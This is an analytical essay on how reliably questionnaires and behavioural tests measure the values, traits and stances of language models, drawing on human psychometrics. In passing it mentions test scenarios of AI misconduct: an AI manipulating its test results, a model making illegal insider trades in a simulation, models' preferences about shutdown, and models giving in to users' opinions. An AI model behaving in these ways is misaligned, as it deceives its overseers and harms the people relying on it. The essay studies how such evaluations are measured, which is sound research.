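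Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open models. They used two questionnaires on values and two on the Big Five personality traits. To measure behaviour, they used 104 real requests for advice or discussion, each with five possible responses. Ratings by 681 people had already linked many of these responses to particular values or traits. The team calculated the probability each model assigned to each response, rather than having the models write their own. To score a trait or value, they averaged the log probabilities of the linked responses within each request, then averaged across the requests that had such responses. A high score means the model assigned relatively high probability to responses that express the trait or value.

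A model's values or traits ranked similarly on two questionnaires about the same subject, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. Correlations between questionnaire results and response probabilities were much lower, averaging 0.11 to 0.31.

The team also asked the models whether an item measured a given trait or value. They scored the replies with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are true. The average score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires. For the realistic requests and responses, every model scored between 0.05 and 0.11, close to chance.

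To see whether these cues caused the consistency, Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, they replaced "Is talkative" with a description of somebody who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. The table shows how much of the variation in item scores depended on which trait or value the item measured. A high figure means that a model gave similar answers to items measuring the same trait or value.

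| | Original items | Rewritten items | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Values | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The fall was clear for personality but could be due to chance for values. The models still recognised many of the rewritten value items (F1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.63), so the rewriting may not have been a strong enough test.

These results support only half of the hypothesis about action. They suggest that behaviour in realistic situations is a better guide than a questionnaire, but that obvious cues make stated answers steadier. A rewording that keeps the cue, such as "quick to forgive" for "forgiving", should change the answer little. The response probabilities were less consistent, as responses linked to the same value had scores no more alike than those in random groups of responses.

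That inconsistency may come partly from the scoring. The probability of a whole response depends on its length and phrasing as well as the values it expresses, which adds a lot of irrelevant variation. The correlations with the questionnaires stayed low after the team corrected for length. When people rated how well the same responses matched their own thinking, the ratings did show some structure by value, though weak (0.08, against 0.02 expected by chance).

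Behaviour moved less than words when the team gave the models personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. Relative to the spread of each profile, questionnaire scores shifted by about 0.7 and response probabilities by 0.37. The questionnaire shifts also resembled real differences between groups of Europeans, while the probability shifts didn't. But a persona is an instruction to answer as somebody else, so a large shift shows that a model complied, which isn't the same kind of instability as changing an answer after a paraphrase.

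Behavioural tests can also make the approved answer obvious. In a dilemma where an AI has manipulated its test results, for example, the approved answer is almost as clear as in a questionnaire item. Behavioural tests therefore have this advantage over questionnaires only when their tasks resemble ordinary use, and many don't.

### Details that a task settles

A question like "Should the city ban petrol cars?" leaves a model to assume details such as when the ban would start and who would be exempt. Suppose a model supports a ban that exempts disabled drivers and opposes one that doesn't. If it assumes the exemption 70% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, its support will fall from 70% to 40% with no change in its view. If it were asked instead to write a letter about a ban with that exemption, it would write a favourable one under both wordings because it wouldn't have to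 guess.

However, the model is steadier here because of the extra detail, and a direct question that mentioned the exemption would have the same effect. The model will also still write against a ban if the request describes one without exemptions, so its position now varies between items instead of between wordings. Each letter is more predictable, but a researcher who wants the model's view of petrol car bans in general still has to decide which ban to ask about.

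A realistic task also includes details that are irrelevant to the issue, and some of them affect the model's choice. In the insider-trading simulation, changing the company's name doubled one model's rate of illegal trades. A real request for a letter would include a city, a deadline and a tone, any of which could change the choice of a model that has no firm view. Concrete tasks are steadier overall only if the relevant details stabilize the model's choice more than the irrelevant ones disturb it. Researchers could test this by adding the same details, one at a time, to both the direct question and the task.

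### Many trials compared with one answer

Behavioural scores often combine many responses. For example, *IssueBench* used 1,000 writing templates per issue, while some studies of stated opinions asked each version of a question once. Averaging makes almost any measurement steadier, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect.

Let $\rho$ be the reliability of a single measurement, and set its total variance to 1. The stable part then has a variance of $\rho$ and the error a variance of $1-\rho$. Averaging *k* measurements with independent errors leaves the stable part unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

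$$\rho_k=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\dfrac{1-\rho}{k}}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a single letter has a reliability of 0.3 and a single direct answer has a reliability of 0.6, so words are steadier than actions. The average of 50 letters has a reliability of 0.96, so actions will look much steadier if a study compares that average with one direct answer. A fair comparison would use the average of 50 direct answers, which has a reliability of 0.99.

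A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of measurements on both sides, varied in the same way. Averaging 50 answers to one wording reduces only the sampling noise, while averaging one answer to each of 50 wordings also reduces the effect of wording. If the letters come from 50 templates and the direct answers from one question, the letters still have an unfair advantage, even if there are 50 of each.

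The same is true of tests on people. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) tested more than 250 people over several days and found that reliability rose with the number of trials, faster for some tasks than for others. Some tasks may also need to be repeated on another day to measure a lasting trait, even if the first day includes many trials.

### Forced choices and habits

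A model with no preference can still look steady if it always breaks ties the same way. Suppose it picks the first of two options 95% of the time, whatever they are. Two rewordings that keep the order will get the same choice 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If the second version also swaps the options, the model will choose the same one only 9.5% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like this in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where its bias towards the first of two work tasks outweighed most differences between them.

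A habit of supporting whatever the user proposes can also make letters look steady. If steadiness comes from a bias or habit, it should disappear when researchers swap the options, reverse the proposal or let the model stay neutral. Mahajan and colleagues found that some models looked committed when dilemmas forced them to choose, but stayed neutral in nearly all of them when allowed to.

Forced questions have the same weakness, so this doesn't mean that words are steadier. The comparison is unfair only if the task forces a choice and the question doesn't. A habit is still useful to know about because it predicts the next letter as well as a conviction would, but it would be a mistake to report it as the model's stance on cars.

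### Tasks and questionnaires in people

Psychologists have directly compared how steady people's questionnaire answers and task performance are, and the questionnaire answers were mostly steadier. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested three groups of students, 154 in total, twice, about three weeks apart. The students did well-known laboratory tasks and filled in a questionnaire on impulsive behaviour. In the Stroop task, for example, they named the colour of a word's letters, which takes longer when the word "red" appears in blue.

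The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people}+\text{error variance}+\text{variance between sessions}}$$

It is close to 1 if people differ a lot from each other and keep their scores from one session to the next. The table shows the questionnaire and one main measure from each task. The first four tasks have two figures because two groups did them.

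| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| Pressing a key when a letter means "don't" | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Stroop: slowing when word and colour conflict | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Slowing when surrounding arrows point the other way | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Time needed to cancel a response | 0.36, 0.49 |
| Speeding up when an arrow shows where to look | 0.70 |
| Responding faster to small numbers with the left hand and large ones with the right | 0.22 |
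| Recognising a large letter faster than the small letters that form it | 0 |

*Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in a much larger set of tests. Its 150 participants repeated dozens of tasks and questionnaires after a few months. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) reports an average reliability of 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks. The questionnaire figure is the reliability of the average of two sessions. If the task figure is too, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of a single session at about 0.67 for questionnaires and 0.29 for tasks.

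Critics said that Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues had overstated the case for questionnaires. The team answered in *Reply to Friedman and Banich* (2019) that the criticism offered no evidence against the questionnaires' higher reliability.

For risk-taking, the gap is larger still. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The tasks mostly used many trials and the questions were mostly single items, so averaging should have made the tasks more reliable. But reports of how often people drink, smoke or gamble averaged 0.60, with smoking at 0.91. Reports of everyday behaviour are therefore fairly stable, and the low reliability is in the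 laboratory tasks.

### Why good experiments rank people badly

People recognised the large letter faster in both sessions, by a similar average amount, even though the reliability of this effect was zero. A project that repeated the Stroop experiment in many laboratories likewise reproduced the effect in every attempt. Experimenters want an effect that nearly everyone shows to the same degree, but such an effect can't reliably rank people because their scores are nearly the same.

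In the arrow task, for example, the first group's typical measurement error was 24 milliseconds for ordinary reaction times and 15 for the slowing caused by conflicting arrows. Yet the reaction times were more reliable, at 0.74 compared with 0.40 for the slowing. If we ignore changes between sessions, the formula implies that the standard deviation between people was about 40 milliseconds for true reaction times and 12 for true slowing. Subtracting one reaction time from another reduced the measurement error, but it reduced the differences between people even more.

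Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, add that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. A task records how people respond to an unusual stimulus in one tightly controlled situation, usually with encouragement to do their best, whereas on a questionnaire people report how they typically behave across many situations. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) mentions a related explanation, that passing influences affect a short laboratory session more than a report covering several weeks.

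Better design and analysis can close much of the gap. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) made people pay more attention to the conflicting information and measured differences between them reliably in fewer than 100 trials per task. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* used a statistical model that separates people's stable differences from the noise in single trials. It found good to excellent reliability in almost all its tasks, although traditional calculations on the same data suggested poor reliability. Eisenberg and colleagues also got reliable scores by combining many tasks, but those scores predicted outcomes such as drinking and personal finances poorly, while the questionnaires predicted them moderately well. The outcomes were also self-reported, which may have favored the questionnaires.

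### Whether this carries over to models

The human figures measure how well a test ranks people, whereas the hypothesis about action is mainly about whether one model keeps its stance when the wording changes. If every model writes letters in favour of the petrol car ban under every wording, the letters can't be used to rank the models, but each model's behaviour is steady. The low reliabilities in people are therefore not evidence that a model's actions will vary more than its words.

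Chance variation between runs matters more when researchers compare models. Suppose two models break a rule in 3% and 3.5% of runs. Even if those underlying rates stay steady, tests of 300 runs each will reverse the ranking about a third of the time. Leading models learn from similar text and are trained in similar ways, so many tests may not distinguish them well. In Hung's study of preferences, for instance, the scores for shutdown barely differed between models.

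The advantage of questionnaires may not carry over to language models, however. Psychologists designed the impulsivity questionnaire to measure lasting differences between people, not differences between models. Models tend to describe themselves in similar, flattering terms, so a questionnaire can be poor at telling them apart, as the Stroop task is with people.

Some causes of error in people have no close equivalent in a model. A model doesn't get tired or improve with practice between separate conversations, and a three-week gap between tests makes no difference unless the developer changes the model. Most of its random error is sampling noise, which researchers can reduce by running thousands of trials. When a model fills in a questionnaire, it can't look back over several weeks of its own behaviour as a person can, so its self-description may lack the experience that helps make human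 self-reports stable.

The rest of the prompt can affect how a model behaves in a test, much as mood and other passing influences can affect how a person behaves in a laboratory task. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, an earlier questionnaire greatly changed how often models gave in to a user's opinion but hardly affected their implicit bias. Repeating a behavioural test in one context will make the result more precise, but only changing the context can show whether the behaviour would persist elsewhere.
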